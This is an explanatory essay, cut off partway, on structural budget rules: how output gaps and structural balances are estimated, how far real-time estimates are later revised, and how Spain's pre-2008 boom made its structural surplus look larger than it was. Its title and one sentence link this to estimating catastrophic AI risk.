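# Fiscal rules based on unobservable quantities, and their lessons for limits on catastrophic AI risk

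## What a structural budget rule limits and how its estimates are made

A fiscal rule is a lasting numerical limit on some part of a government's budget, such as its deficit, debt or spending. Governments adopt these rules to restrain their tendencies to run deficits that are too large and to spend most freely when the economy is already booming. *How to select fiscal rules* (Eyraud, Lledó and colleagues, 2017), a guide from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), attributes both tendencies mostly to politics.

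Some budget rules limit a figure that anyone can look up, such as this year's deficit. Structural budget rules limit the structural balance, which is roughly the balance the budget would show if the economy were at its normal level and nothing exceptional had happened. Economists have to estimate this balance because nobody can observe it, and they often change the estimate after the government has spent the money. Governments have faced this problem for more than twenty years. A limit on catastrophic AI risk (the probability, over a stated period, that AI causes harm on a stated very large scale) would have the same problem, because that probability also has to be estimated.

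### Why a fixed deficit ceiling works badly

The simplest rule sets a ceiling on the deficit as a percentage of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces in a year. The public can understand it, auditors can check it, and it directly affects the growth of debt. Its weakness is that the deficit changes with the economy even when government policy does not. In a recession, the deficit grows because people earn and buy less, which reduces tax receipts, and more people claim unemployment benefit. In a boom, the reverse happens.

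A country with a 3% deficit ceiling might run a deficit of 2.5% of GDP in a normal year. A recession that adds one percentage point brings the deficit to 3.5%, so the government must raise taxes or cut spending by 0.5% of GDP just when households and firms are cutting back too. A boom of the same size lowers the deficit to 1.5%, and the government can spend another 1.5% of GDP and still comply, although the extra revenue will disappear when the boom ends. Economists call this pattern procyclical, meaning that the budget makes the economy's swings larger. Eyraud and colleagues add that the forced cuts tend to fall on public investment, which politicians find easier to cut than day-to-day spending.

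The European Union ran into this problem in the first downturn after it launched the euro. The Maastricht Treaty had set reference values of 3% of GDP for deficits and 60% for debt, and the Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 added procedures for enforcing them. The Pact allowed a deficit above 3% to count as exceptional if GDP fell by at least 2% in a year, or by at least 0.75% with further evidence of a severe downturn. A long stretch of weak growth without such a fall did not qualify.

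Growth weakened from 2001, and France and Germany exceeded the 3% deficit limit. According to the European Central Bank (ECB) paper *The Reform of the Stability and Growth Pact* (2005), the European Commission recommended the next steps of the excessive deficit procedure against both countries in November 2003. The member states' finance ministers declined to take them and suspended the procedures. The European Court of Justice later annulled the ministers' conclusions but confirmed that they had discretion in applying the procedure.

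The reform of March 2005 kept the 3% ceiling and gave structural targets a much larger place beside it. Each government would now have its own medium-term objective, adjusted for the state of the economy and net of one-off items. For countries in the euro area the objective had to lie between a deficit of 1% of GDP and a balance or surplus. A country that fell short was to improve its adjusted balance by 0.5% of GDP a year as a benchmark, with more effort in good times and possibly less in bad ones. (Ministers had already agreed on a similar yearly improvement in 2002 and 2003, so the idea was not wholly new.)

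The economic case for the change is fairly strong. A government under a structural rule can let its deficit widen in a recession without breaking the rule, but it cannot spend the extra revenue from a boom. The structural balance also tracks the government's decisions. If it worsens by 1% of GDP, the government has probably cut taxes or raised spending by about that much, whereas an equal rise in the ordinary deficit may only mean that the economy has slowed. Commission officials, writing in a personal capacity on the economics site VoxEU in 2019, called the older rules overly crude and the newer ones clear progress, but conceded that the newer rules depend on a quantity nobody can observe.

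### The formula, and one deficit with two verdicts

Potential output is the level of output an economy can sustain without rising inflation. The output gap is actual output minus potential output, as a percentage of potential output:

output gap = 100 × (actual output − potential output) / potential output

The gap is positive in a boom and negative in a slump. The semi-elasticity is the change in the budget balance, in percentage points of GDP, for each percentage point of output gap. Multiplying the two gives the cyclical component, the part of the balance that comes from the state of the economy. The structural balance is what remains after taking out the cyclical component and any one-offs:

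structural balance = budget balance − one-offs − (semi-elasticity × output gap)

Suppose a government runs a deficit of 2% of GDP (a balance of −2%), with no one-offs and a semi-elasticity of 0.5. If economists estimate the output gap at −2%, the cyclical component is 0.5 × (−2) = −1 and the structural balance is −2 − (−1) = −1, a structural deficit of 1% of GDP. If they estimate the gap at +1%, the cyclical component is +0.5 and the structural balance is −2 − 0.5 = −2.5, a structural deficit of 2.5%.

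The cash figures are the same in both cases. If the objective allows a structural deficit of 1%, the government complies under the first estimate but is 1.5 points over the limit under the second. Correcting that excess at the European benchmark of 0.5% a year would take three years of tax rises or spending cuts. Every one-point error in the output gap shifts the estimated structural balance by half a point.

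After the 2005 reform, the sign of the output gap mattered as well as its size, because the rule required more fiscal effort in good times and defined these as periods when output exceeds potential. The ECB immediately saw a danger that this requirement would rarely apply. It noted that past real-time assessments had mostly shown negative gaps and that officials had seldom judged times to be good.

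### Where the semi-elasticity comes from

A semi-elasticity of 0.5 is close to the European norm. Mourre, Astarita and Princen (2014), in *Adjusting the budget balance for the business cycle*, put the EU average at 0.50, with national values from 0.31 to 0.65. Their formula is

ε = (ηR − 1) × R/Y − (ηG − 1) × G/Y

where ε is the semi-elasticity, R/Y is revenue as a share of GDP and G/Y is spending as a share of GDP. The terms ηR and ηG are the percentage changes in revenue and in spending when output moves by 1% relative to potential.

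Revenue rises and falls roughly in line with GDP, so ηR is near 1 and the first term nearly disappears. Spending hardly reacts, apart from unemployment benefits, so ηG is near zero and the second term is close to the share of spending in GDP. For example, suppose potential output is 100, and the government spends 50 regardless of actual output and collects half of actual output in tax. At an output of 100, the budget balances. At an output of 98, the government collects 49 and still spends 50, so an output gap of −2% produces a deficit of about 1% of GDP. Budgets therefore vary more with the economy in countries with large governments.

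In the actual calculation, the Commission needs an elasticity for each of five kinds of revenue (personal income tax, corporate income tax, indirect taxes, social contributions and non-tax revenue) and one for spending related to unemployment. Most of these are the product of two numbers. For income tax, the two numbers are how strongly receipts respond to earnings and how strongly earnings respond to the output gap. Some values are assumptions. For example, the Commission sets the elasticity of indirect taxes at 1 for every country but Italy, because the national estimates varied widely for no clear reason.

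Estimating the semi-elasticity is also circular. Carroll (2019) points out in *Estimating Ireland's Budgetary Semi-Elasticities* that it depends on estimates of the output gap, because economists use them to measure how earnings or profits respond to the gap. Still, the semi-elasticity is steadier than the output gap. National semi-elasticities moved by between −0.02 and +0.15 when the Commission adopted new elasticities in 2014, and a later update by Mourre, Poissonnier and Lausegger, in *The Semi-Elasticities Underlying the Cyclically-Adjusted Budget Balance*, again produced fairly small changes. With an output gap of 2%, a change of 0.15 moves the structural balance by only 0.3 points, while a two-point error in the gap itself moves it by a full point.

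Estimating the structural balance also requires a separate judgement about which items are one-offs. *Real-Time Analysis of the Revisions to the Structural Position of Public Finances* (Burriel, González-Díez and colleagues, 2021) describes these as non-recurrent items worth at least 0.1% of GDP, such as the bank rescues of 2008 to 2012 or the proceeds of an exceptional tax amnesty. Receipts from selling telecommunications licences are another common example. A finance ministry has an obvious incentive to label costly measures as one-offs, which removes them from the structural balance, and to leave lucrative one-offs in.

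### Three ways to estimate potential output

A **statistical filter** needs only the record of GDP. It draws a smooth line through the series, and economists read the line as potential output and the distance from it as the output gap. The best-known version, the Hodrick–Prescott filter, chooses the trend τ that makes this total as small as possible, where y is actual output, usually in logarithms:

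Σ (yₜ − τₜ)² + λ × Σ [(τₜ₊₁ − τₜ) − (τₜ − τₜ₋₁)]²

The first sum grows as the line moves away from actual output, and the second grows as the line's slope changes from year to year. The economist sets the balance between them by choosing λ. At zero, the trend equals actual output, so the gap is always zero. At a very high value, the trend becomes a straight line, and every departure from it counts as a boom or slump. Kangur, Kirabaeva and colleagues (2019), in *How Informative Are Real Time Output Gap Estimates in Europe?*, credit such filters with simplicity and transparency but object that a smooth line may have little to do with the level of output an economy can sustain without inflation.

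A **production function** builds potential output from its ingredients. In the version that *The OECD Potential Output Estimation Methodology* (2019) sets out for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the ingredients are labour, capital other than housing, and labour efficiency:

output = (efficiency × labour)ᵃ × capital¹⁻ᵃ

The exponent *a* is a fixed share between 0 and 1. Economists cannot measure efficiency directly, so they estimate it as the part of output that labour and capital do not explain. They then calculate potential output by running the formula again with labour at its normal level and a smoothed version of efficiency.

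Normal labour depends on the structural unemployment rate, the rate consistent with stable wage growth, which also can't be observed directly. The European Commission, which also uses a production function, calls its structural rate the NAWRU, and the figures for Italy and Spain were openly disputed. The method is attractive because it can attribute slow potential growth to a shrinking workforce, weak investment or poor productivity. But it applies a filter to both labour and efficiency, so it also has the filter's problems.

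A **multivariate filter** also fits a smooth trend to output, but it uses other evidence about whether the economy is overheating. The IMF version uses the Phillips curve, which links inflation to the output gap, and Okun's law, which links unemployment to the gap. It estimates potential output and structural unemployment together, finding paths that fit the data on output, inflation and unemployment. When output surges, the filter attributes more of the surge to potential output if inflation stays steady, and more to the gap if inflation rises.

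That is closer to the definition of potential output, provided that inflation reliably shows when output is above potential, which it often doesn't. The VoxEU column lists cheap oil, cheap imports and weak wage pressure as reasons why inflation can stay low after a slump has ended. Some researchers have added credit and house prices, to detect booms that affect property prices before consumer prices. IMF staff have warned that such unsustainable output is very difficult to identify at the time, and would use the adjusted figure as a warning alongside the usual one.

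### Why the latest year is the hardest

Filters estimate the trend most reliably in the middle of a series. An economist in 2005 can judge whether 1995 was a boom year by looking at the years before and after it, but for the latest year only the earlier data exist. Suppose output has grown by 2% a year for a decade and then grows by 4%. This could be the start of a boom, or the economy could have become permanently more productive, and the data so far fit either explanation. A few more years of data will usually settle the question, and the estimated trend will change accordingly. Economists call this the end-point problem, and it is awkward for fiscal rules because the budget concerns the latest year.

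The usual remedy is to extend the data with forecasts. Kangur and colleagues run their filter on past data plus five years of forecasts for output, inflation and unemployment, so that the current year is no longer the last in the series. This makes the estimate steadier, but also makes it depend on the forecasts, because where forecasters expect the economy to go affects a smooth trend's value today.

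A simplified example shows how much this can matter. Let potential output today be the average of output three years ago and output three years from now. Output was 94 three years ago and is 100 today, and forecasters expect it to grow about 3% a year, reaching 109 in three years. Potential output today is then (94 + 109) / 2 = 101.5, and the output gap is about −1.5%. If an unforeseen recession means output reaches only 103, the same calculation gives potential output of 98.5 and a gap of about +1.5%. Today's output is still 100, but the estimate now shows a mild boom instead of a mild slump. With a semi-elasticity of 0.5, the structural balance for that year is 1.5% of GDP worse than the government believed.

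Errors of this kind matter more because growth forecasts tend to be too optimistic, especially those for several years ahead. Kangur and colleagues explain that the IMF's central forecast describes the most likely course of events, which almost never includes a severe recession. They also point to an informal convention that the output gap should close by the end of the five-year forecast. An economist who starts with a negative gap must therefore forecast fast growth, which raises the estimate of today's potential output and helps to keep today's gap negative.

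The end-point problem distorts estimates of the level of potential output more than estimates of its long-run growth rate. The EU made some use of this in 2011, when it added a limit on the growth of government spending, tied to the medium-term growth rate of potential output. This limit still depends on an estimate, but according to the VoxEU column, the uncertainty about potential growth is almost ten times smaller than the uncertainty about the level of potential output.

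### Why an estimate changes after the budget

The real-time estimate is the one available when the decision was made. A revision is a later estimate for the same year minus the real-time estimate. If economists first put a year's gap at −2% and later at +1%, the revision is +3 points. With a semi-elasticity of 0.5, the estimated structural balance for that year then falls by 1.5 points.

Forecasters can check an inflation forecast against measured inflation, but they can't check even later estimates of potential output against a true figure, because potential output is never observed. Kangur and colleagues therefore judge estimates by stability instead of accuracy, looking at how far and how often they change. Stability is a weaker test, because an estimate could stay the same for years and be wrong throughout.

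Some revisions come from new data on observable quantities. Statistical offices correct their first figures for GDP, tax receipts and spending, sometimes by a lot. These corrections need not change the output gap much. Burriel and colleagues note that the British GDP figure for 2009 later rose by 11%, largely because of new accounting standards, but estimated potential output rose by 12% and the gap barely changed.

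Other revisions reflect new information about the trend. Even if the figures for a given year don't change, later years can change economists' estimate of what was normal at the time. The recession in the simplified example above led to this kind of revision.

Kangur and colleagues ran the same filter several times to separate the effects of data corrections and forecast errors. To isolate the first, they used the final, corrected data but ended the series at the year in question. To isolate the second, they kept the original data but replaced the forecasts with the growth that actually followed. They found that data corrections explained little of the revision to the IMF's output gaps and forecast errors a good deal more. For the Commission's structural balances, however, Burriel and colleagues found that data corrections mattered as much as errors about potential output. The two findings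 can be reconciled because a structural balance contains the recorded budget balance as well as the output gap, so corrected figures for taxes and spending change it directly.

The remaining source of revisions is changes in method. Economists may adopt a different filter, treat unemployment differently or, as in 2014, re-estimate the elasticities. These changes alter estimates of past structural balances even though the facts about those years are the same. Kangur and colleagues could not isolate this effect cleanly. Their "judgement" component is the difference between the IMF's published gaps and the output of their filter, so it combines expert opinion with whatever other methods staff were using at the time. It accounted for about half of the total.

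Method is the only one of these causes that officials choose. In the EU, the choice went through the Output Gap Working Group, which includes representatives of every member state, so the governments bound by the limit had a say in how to measure compliance. The group approved the 2014 elasticities, and the EU has also accepted changes to the common method for particular countries.

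## How far output gap estimates are later revised in the United States and Europe

Economists test real-time estimates by reconstructing the estimate a method would have produced at the time and comparing it with the same method's estimate years later. The best-known test covers the United States.

### Eight methods tested on American data

Orphanides and van Norden (2001), in *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, applied eight common methods to every quarter from 1966 to 1997. (A journal published the paper in 2002.) The methods ranged from a straight trend line to the Hodrick–Prescott filter and two models that also used inflation. For each method they calculated three versions of the gap:

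- The **real-time** estimate uses only the figures published by the quarter in question.
- The **quasi-real-time** estimate uses the corrected figures available in 2000, but stops at the quarter in question.
- The **final** estimate uses the corrected figures for the whole period.

Real-time and quasi-real-time estimates differ only because the data were later corrected. The final estimate differs from the quasi-real-time one because it also uses data from the quarters that followed.

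The revisions were about as large as the gap itself. With the Hodrick–Prescott filter, the final gap had a standard deviation of 1.65% of output, while the root-mean-square revision, which gives large revisions extra weight, was 1.83 percentage points, a ratio of 1.11. Since the final gap averaged almost exactly zero, an estimate of zero every quarter would have been slightly closer to the final figures than the filter's initial estimates were. The ratio was above 1 for six of the eight methods.

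The real-time and final estimates also disagreed about whether output was above or below potential in 22% of quarters for the best method and 49% for the two worst. The correlation between one quarter's revision and the next was between 0.80 and 0.96, so if the estimate for one quarter was too low, the estimate made a year later was probably too low as well.

Around the peaks of booms, all eight methods underestimated the output gap in real time, seven of them by more than 1.5 percentage points on average. Underestimating the gap makes a structural rule too lenient, and a boom is a bad time for that.

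Revisions came mainly from hindsight rather than from data corrections. For the Hodrick–Prescott filter, hindsight produced a typical revision of 1.60 points and data corrections produced 0.66, so more accurate initial data would have left most of the end-point problem in place. Using inflation data didn't help either. When Orphanides and van Norden added a Phillips curve to one of the simpler models, the typical revision rose from 2.78 to 3.97 points. The extra equation added information about overheating, but also parameters that economists would have had to estimate from a short run of data.

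These figures probably understate the problem, because the final estimates may be wrong too. A team of experienced forecasters might do better than the tests, which applied simple methods mechanically, but the staff of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, did not in the 1980s and early 1990s. Their typical revision was 2.84 points, larger than the 2.44-point standard deviation of the gap.

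### Whether the Federal Reserve improved

The Federal Reserve's staff estimate the gap before each interest-rate meeting, combining several methods with their own judgement. The Fed publishes these estimates about five years later. Edge and Rudd (2016), in *Real-Time Properties of the Federal Reserve's Output Gap*, found that the estimates were much more reliable for 1994–2006 than for 1980–1992. They judged reliability against the staff's estimates from about two years after the end of each period, which they treated as final.

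In an earlier version of the paper, Edge and Rudd (2012) ran six purely statistical methods over similar periods, and five showed no comparable improvement. This suggested that the staff's estimates had improved because of their judgement or their practice of pooling several methods. But Edge and Rudd warned that the improvement might not last, because the economy had just been through the financial crisis.

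Quast and Wolters (2023), in *The Federal Reserve's Output Gap*, repeated the comparison with the estimates of December 2016 as the final figures. Most of the improvement disappeared:

| Period | Typical revision, final figures of Edge and Rudd | Ratio to the gap | Typical revision, final figures of December 2016 | Ratio to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1992 | 2.79 points | 1.13 | 2.88 points | 1.21 |
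| 1994–2006 | 0.80 points | 0.53 | 1.32 points | 0.92 |

The remaining fall in the ratio, from 1.21 to 0.92, is not statistically significant. The result differs mainly because of a single revision in March 2012, when the staff lowered their estimates of potential output as far back as 2001, which raised the gaps for the years before the crisis. Because of the five-year delay, nobody outside the Fed could have known about this revision before 2017, a year after Edge and Rudd published their article.

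Quast and Wolters found that the three largest revisions all followed recessions, so a test that ends before the next recession will tend to make the estimates look too reliable. Their own update for 2007–2014, where the ratio is only 0.57, calls for the same caution because its final figures date from two years after the period ended. The same interval had made the estimates for 1994–2006 look more reliable than they were. Estimates from the statistical methods also improved in 2007–2014, so the output gap may simply have become easier to estimate.

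The two sides agree that the staff's errors stopped going mostly in one direction. In the 1980s the staff's real-time gaps were too low by more than 2 points on average. For 1994–2006 the average error was close to zero, whichever final figures one uses, though the staff still made large errors.

### Euro area estimates that were nearly always too low

The IMF's estimates for the euro area did go mostly in one direction. Kangur and colleagues took the IMF's autumn estimate of each year's gap, from 1994 to 2017, and compared it with the figure for the same year in the autumn 2017 database. Averages for the four largest economies were:

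| Country | Average real-time gap | Average gap in the 2017 figures | Years with a positive real-time gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | −2.7% | −1.4% | 0 |
| France | −2.1% | −1.0% | 0 |
| Spain | −1.9% | −0.4% | 5 |
| Germany | −1.3% | −0.2% | 4 |

In 24 years, IMF staff never judged at the time that France or Italy was producing more than its potential. Finland's average output gap was −2.0% in the original estimates and +0.1% in the revised ones. Ireland was an exception, with an average close to zero in both. Across the euro area, only about one revision in six was downward, and a few countries accounted for those. The estimates for 1994–2004 were also too low, so the financial crisis worsened the pattern but did not create it. *Real-Time Measures of the Output Gap and Fiscal Policy Stance* (Virkola, 2014) found a similar bias in other institutions' estimates, although the IMF and the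 Commission often disagreed about the same country in the same year.

A negative average gap may not be a mistake. Some economists argue that economies spend more time below potential than above it, because employers usually respond to a slump by cutting jobs rather than wages. The usual filters make the gap average about zero in the long run, so they revise away a long negative spell whether or not it was real. If these economists are right, some real-time estimates may have been closer to the truth than the later ones.

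Kangur and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence against this view, at least as a full explanation. IMF staff put the gap at around −2% in France, Italy, Finland and Portugal even in years when unemployment was below its long-run average. Inflation also stayed at or just below 2% in many countries, when a large and lasting shortfall in demand should have pushed it down. Neither piece of evidence is conclusive, because the mismatch between the gap and unemployment is less visible when they use estimates of structural unemployment instead of the long-run average, and the link between inflation and the gap is loose. But together they make it likely that staff overestimated potential output.

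Kangur and colleagues also used their filter experiments to estimate how much each cause contributed. With countries weighted by GDP, data corrections lowered the real-time gaps by 0.1 points, forecast errors by about 0.7 and judgement by almost 1 point. The total is somewhat more than the actual average revision of 1.4 points because the IMF's 2017 figures did not come purely from the filter. In Italy, forecast errors accounted for 1.1 points and judgement for 1.6. Because judgement also covers differences of method, the figure doesn't prove that staff were too optimistic by that amount. Kangur and colleagues suggest that staff may have expected too much from economic reforms, but they could not identify the cause.

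They also found that the revisions were partly predictable. Revisions in the first year or two were small and had no pattern, but after that, earlier revisions helped to predict later ones. Forecasters using all the available information would have noticed that their estimates kept rising and adjusted the next one. The IMF could in principle have corrected some of the bias at the time, although it would have needed several years of revisions to recognise it.

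### What a one-sided error does to a structural rule

Errors that usually go in the same direction can affect debt very differently from random errors that are just as large in a typical year, because random errors average out to about zero.

Suppose a rule allows a structural deficit of 0.5% of GDP, the semi-elasticity is 0.5, and the output gap is −2.7% in real time but −1.4% in later estimates, matching Italy's averages. In real time, the cyclical component is −1.35% of GDP, so the government can run an actual deficit of 0.5 + 1.35 = 1.85% of GDP and comply. With the later estimate, the cyclical component is only −0.7% of GDP, so the structural deficit was 1.85 − 0.7 = 1.15% of GDP. The government therefore exceeded the limit by 0.65% of GDP, although official figures at the time showed that it was complying.

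If the error were random, the rule would be too loose in some years and too strict by a similar amount in others, so the extra borrowing would roughly cancel out and debt would not drift upwards. That could take a long time when errors persist, as the American ones did, and the rule would still be wrong in individual years. With a one-sided error, the government borrows about 0.65% of GDP too much every year, which adds 13% of GDP to its debt over 20 years, before interest.

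A structural rule does not naturally correct this. By the time economists revise the estimate, the government has already borrowed the money, and the next budget relies on a new estimate that is also too low. The rule is supposed to keep the average deficit over booms and slumps near its target, which works only if the estimated gaps average zero.

Kangur and colleagues made a rough calculation of how biased output gap estimates could affect public debt in the euro area. If governments had relied on estimates with the same bias as the IMF's, their budgets would have been too loose by 0.7% to 0.9% of GDP a year. Over 19 years, this would have added about 15% of GDP to debt on average, and close to 25% in the countries with the largest bias. The calculation leaves out interest and any effect of the budget on growth.

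Kangur and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Eyraud and other IMF economists that examined euro area governments' own output gap estimates, sent to the Commission between 2003 and 2016. Those estimates were too low by 1.3 points on average, which made the adjusted balances look about 0.5% of GDP better each year than they later appeared.

A one-sided error is easier to correct than a random one, because anyone who knows its usual size can subtract it. Kempkes, in a 2014 study that Kangur and colleagues summarise, proposed that fiscal rules include a regular check on whether the cyclical components have averaged out. Nobody can subtract a random error in advance, so the usual protection is a safety margin, a target somewhat stricter than the real limit, which also helps against one-sided errors.

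### Whether the error raised debt

Output gap estimates had larger errors in countries with high public debt. The IMF later revised its estimates up by an average of 1.1% of potential output in the more indebted euro area countries and 0.5% in the others. Debt also exceeded the IMF's five-year forecasts by more in countries with larger revisions.

Kangur and colleagues then tested whether this association held after accounting for other influences, such as existing debt, inflation, unemployment and elections. Their regression covered 11 countries from 1994 to 2012. An upward revision of average size was associated with a primary balance (the budget balance before interest payments) that was lower by 0.8% to 1.2% of GDP a year. This difference is at least as large as the direct arithmetic implies.

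The result still does not establish that bad estimates caused the borrowing. Disappointing growth could explain both, because it reduces tax revenue and leads economists to lower their estimates of past potential output. Heavy borrowing could also have caused the revisions, if it led to a debt crisis and the lost output pulled down the estimated trend for earlier years. Kangur and colleagues include some controls for these possibilities but say they did not examine reverse causation in much depth. Their regression also uses the IMF's estimates instead of the ones finance ministries had at the time. They conclude that further research is needed to show whether the estimates led governments to run looser budgets than they wanted.

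The bias probably weakened structural rules, since this follows from the formula wherever governments relied on the estimates. It is much less certain how much of Europe's debt came from the bias, because some governments would have borrowed the money anyway.

### Evidence from 2024 to 2026

More recent studies give little reason to think the problem has gone away. Cattelan and Nandwa (2024), in *Output Gap Uncertainty and Fiscal Policy Adjustment in Real-Time in Emerging Economies*, compared the IMF's spring estimates with its autumn 2022 figures for 39 advanced and 73 emerging economies, starting in 1998. On average, estimates were revised up by 0.8 points in advanced economies and 1.2 points in emerging ones. Revisions also varied more in emerging economies, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points against 2.4, so a structural rule would be harder to operate there.

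They too found that revisions were predictable. In advanced economies, when the spring estimate of the gap was one point more negative, the later upward revision was about half a point larger. A finance ministry could have inferred from this pattern that a very negative estimate was probably too negative.

Cattelan and Nandwa also found that, in advanced economies, later figures for the cyclically adjusted primary balance were better than the spring estimates by about 0.65% of GDP on average, although upward revisions to the output gap should have made them worse. They point out that budget estimates also go wrong because governments don't carry out their plans exactly, and these errors may have outweighed the errors in the gap. An output gap estimate that is too low therefore makes the structural balance look too good only if everything else in the budget estimate is right.

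Data corrections were a secondary cause of revisions in the older American study, but the pandemic made them more important. Giannone and Primiceri, in *How real-time data misled policymakers during the post-COVID recovery* (September 2025), compared forecasts with the first GDP releases and with later data. Professional forecasters in the United States and the ECB in the euro area had predicted the first releases fairly well. Statistical offices then raised their GDP figures substantially for much of 2020–2024, which showed that the recovery had been stronger than it had appeared at the time. Policymakers had therefore probably overestimated spare capacity. The ECB (2023) also concluded that data corrections play a significant role in revisions to international institutions' estimates for the euro area.

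Estimates of potential output have also been revised a lot, in both directions. *Revising potential* (Sobiech Pellegrini, 2025), by an economist at Poland's finance ministry, found that between autumn 2021 and spring 2024 the Commission lowered its estimates for eighteen member states and raised them for eight. The method can produce strange results, as it did for Poland. Refugees from Ukraine enlarged the Polish workforce in 2022, which should raise potential output. But output didn't rise in proportion, so the shortfall appeared in the production function as lower efficiency, which the method projected forward for years. Together with other data changes, this helped cut Poland's projected total potential growth for 2025–2031 from about 22% to 15%. A year later, the Commission reversed about half of the reduction in the efficiency trend.

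Newer methods may do better. In *Measuring the euro area output gap*, Barigozzi, Lissona and Luciani (2026) report substantially smaller revisions than other models produce. They also estimate that the euro area had less spare capacity in 2012–2024 than official institutions believed, and attribute its weak growth to low potential output instead of a long slump. If they are right, the official gaps remained too low long after economists had documented the bias. However, they tested their revisions in quasi-real time, using data that had already been corrected, so the test leaves out the kind of errors in early GDP figures that misled policymakers after the pandemic.

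## Spain before 2008, when boom revenue was judged permanent

On 3 March 2008, the European Commission finished checking Spain's budget plans against the Stability and Growth Pact. Its assessment, *Spain* (2008), put the 2007 surplus at 1.8% of GDP and the output gap at −0.5%. Multiplying the gap by a semi-elasticity a little below 0.5 gives a cyclical component of about −0.2% of GDP, so the structural surplus was 1.8 − (−0.2) = 2.0%. According to the assessment, Spain's plans would meet its objective of a structural balance of zero "by a large margin" in every year to 2010.

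Spain's economy had grown by about 3¾% a year for twelve years, against about 2% in the euro area, and house building had reached a record. Yet the official estimate put output slightly below its normal level, so none of the budget surplus counted as a product of the boom.

### How the housing boom raised both revenue and potential output

While the boom was still going on, Commission economists Martinez-Mongay, Maza Lasierra and Yaniz Igal (2007) calculated in *Asset Booms and Tax Receipts* that a home worth €100,000 in 1995 would have sold for almost €300,000 in 2006. By then builders were starting about 750,000 homes a year, three times the usual number and more than in Germany, France and Italy combined.

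The boom raised tax receipts. Buyers paid value-added tax (VAT) on new homes, and property and finance companies paid tax on unusually high profits. Taxes and social contributions rose from about 32.5% of GDP in 1995 to about 37% in 2006, even though the government cut income tax twice in that period. It cut income and corporate taxes again from January 2007 and expected revenue to fall by about a quarter of a percentage point of GDP, but revenue rose by about half a point.

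The structural balance formula is poorly suited to this kind of revenue because it removes only the revenue attributed to the output gap and assumes that revenue rises roughly in line with GDP. If the estimated gap is close to zero, all the tax on expensive new homes counts as structural. Even with a correct estimate of the gap, much of that tax would have counted as structural, because receipts had grown faster than GDP.

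The boom also raised the estimate of potential output. The European Commission's *Cyclical Adjustment of Budget Balances* (2008) sets out the production function in use that spring, which gave labour a weight of 0.63 and capital 0.37. Capital, including buildings, entered the formula at its actual level, unlike labour and efficiency. A new block of flats therefore raised potential output as much as a new factory of the same value. House building made up 9% of Spain's GDP, compared with 5% in the euro area.

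The Commission calculated the labour input by multiplying the working-age population by the trend share of people in the workforce, then subtracting structural unemployment. Spain's population had grown by more than 3 million in five years, mainly through immigration. Actual unemployment had fallen from 18.4% in 1995 to 8.6% in 2006, and officials believed that structural unemployment had fallen significantly too. Later changes to that estimate caused a separate dispute.

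The Commission estimated that Spain's potential output grew by 3.7% in 2007, with labour and capital each contributing about 1¾ points. Actual output grew at almost the same rate, 3.8%, so the estimated output gap hardly moved, going from −0.6% in 2005 to −0.4% in 2007. A boom that lasts long enough can disappear from the output gap because estimated potential output gradually rises too.

### What the officials already suspected

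Martinez-Mongay and his co-authors estimated that between 50% and 75% of the rise in Spain's tax revenue since 1995 might be temporary. The rise was about 4¼ points of GDP, so the temporary part would be roughly 2.1 to 3.2 points, more than the 2007 budget surplus. They warned that the standard elasticities could overstate structural revenue in such a boom, and advised Spain to be careful about tax cuts and unfunded spending increases.

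Their paper appeared in November 2007, four months before the official assessment, and Yaniz Igal worked on both. The assessment repeats the upper estimate of 75% and contains several other warnings. In one footnote, the officials explain that they used a statistical filter to study Spain's trade deficit because the agreed production function might overestimate potential output. Elsewhere they point out that the method does not distinguish housing from investment that adds more to future growth.

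The doubts did affect the verdict slightly. The Pact required a country that had reached its objective to avoid procyclical policies in good times. Spain's negative output gap, read mechanically, implied bad times. The officials thought this implausible given Spain's rapid job growth, relatively high inflation and external deficit of about 9% of GDP, so they classed 2007 as neutral, but not as good.

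This classification mattered because Spain planned to let its structural surplus shrink by about 0.4% of GDP in 2008. The European Commission accepted that the budget might be slightly expansionary, but found it in line with the Pact on the grounds that Spain was not in good times. The officials had noticed most of the estimate's flaws, but the production function was the agreed reference method, and their warnings did not change the structural balance used to judge compliance.

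### The 2007 balance recalculated

The Commission later revised its estimates for the boom considerably. Burriel and colleagues, economists at the Bank of Spain, compared its first estimates with those of autumn 2020. In the later estimates, Spain's potential GDP for 2007 was lower by 3.9% of GDP. The average output gap for 2003–2007 changed from slightly negative to +3.2%, and the average cyclical component became +1.7% of GDP.

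A rough calculation from the Commission's spring 2008 figures shows how the lower potential output changes the 2007 structural balance. By that spring, the recorded surplus had risen to 2.2% of GDP. The semi-elasticity is rounded to 0.5, and there are no one-off items.

1. Let actual output be 100. An output gap of −0.4% means that potential output was about 100.4.
2. The cyclical component was 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.2% of GDP, so the structural balance was 2.2 − (−0.2) = +2.4%.
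3. Reducing potential output by 3.9 gives 96.5, and the gap becomes 100 × (100 − 96.5) / 96.5 = +3.6%.
4. The cyclical component is now 0.5 × 3.6 = +1.8% of GDP, and the structural balance is 2.2 − 1.8 = +0.4%.

This illustrative calculation keeps the recorded surplus and GDP for 2007 fixed, so the Commission's own revised balance may differ somewhat. But it suggests that about five-sixths of the structural surplus came from overestimating potential output.

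Spain would still have met its objective in 2007, but only barely. The assessment of its economy would have changed more. An output gap of +3.6% clearly indicates good times, and it would have been much harder to approve a looser budget for 2008.

The earlier boom years look worse. Spain's recorded balance averaged +0.9% of GDP in 2003–2007, according to figures from spring 2008. Subtracting the revised cyclical component of 1.7% leaves an average structural deficit of about 0.8%. This figure is also rough, but Spain was probably running a structural deficit, on average, during one of the strongest booms in its recent history.

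Neither calculation removes the unusually high tax receipts from housing and profits. If receipts worth 2.1% to 3.2% of GDP were temporary, as the Commission economists thought possible, the structural balance for 2007 would have been a deficit of roughly 1.7% to 2.8%. The two corrections may partly overlap, so this range is less reliable than the +0.4% figure.

### From stimulus to tightening

When the financial crisis arrived, Spain appeared to have plenty of room to borrow. It had a budget surplus, and its public debt was only about 36% of GDP. The government gave taxpayers €400 each, cut other taxes, supported the car and tourism industries, and set up a fund for local public works that began spending in the second quarter of 2009.

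Spain's budget went from a surplus of 2.2% of GDP in 2007 to a deficit of 10.3% in 2009. The Commission estimated the 2009 output gap at −3.6%, which explained only about 1.5 points of the deficit. The estimated structural balance therefore fell by about 11 points in two years, from a surplus of 2.4% to a deficit of almost 9%.

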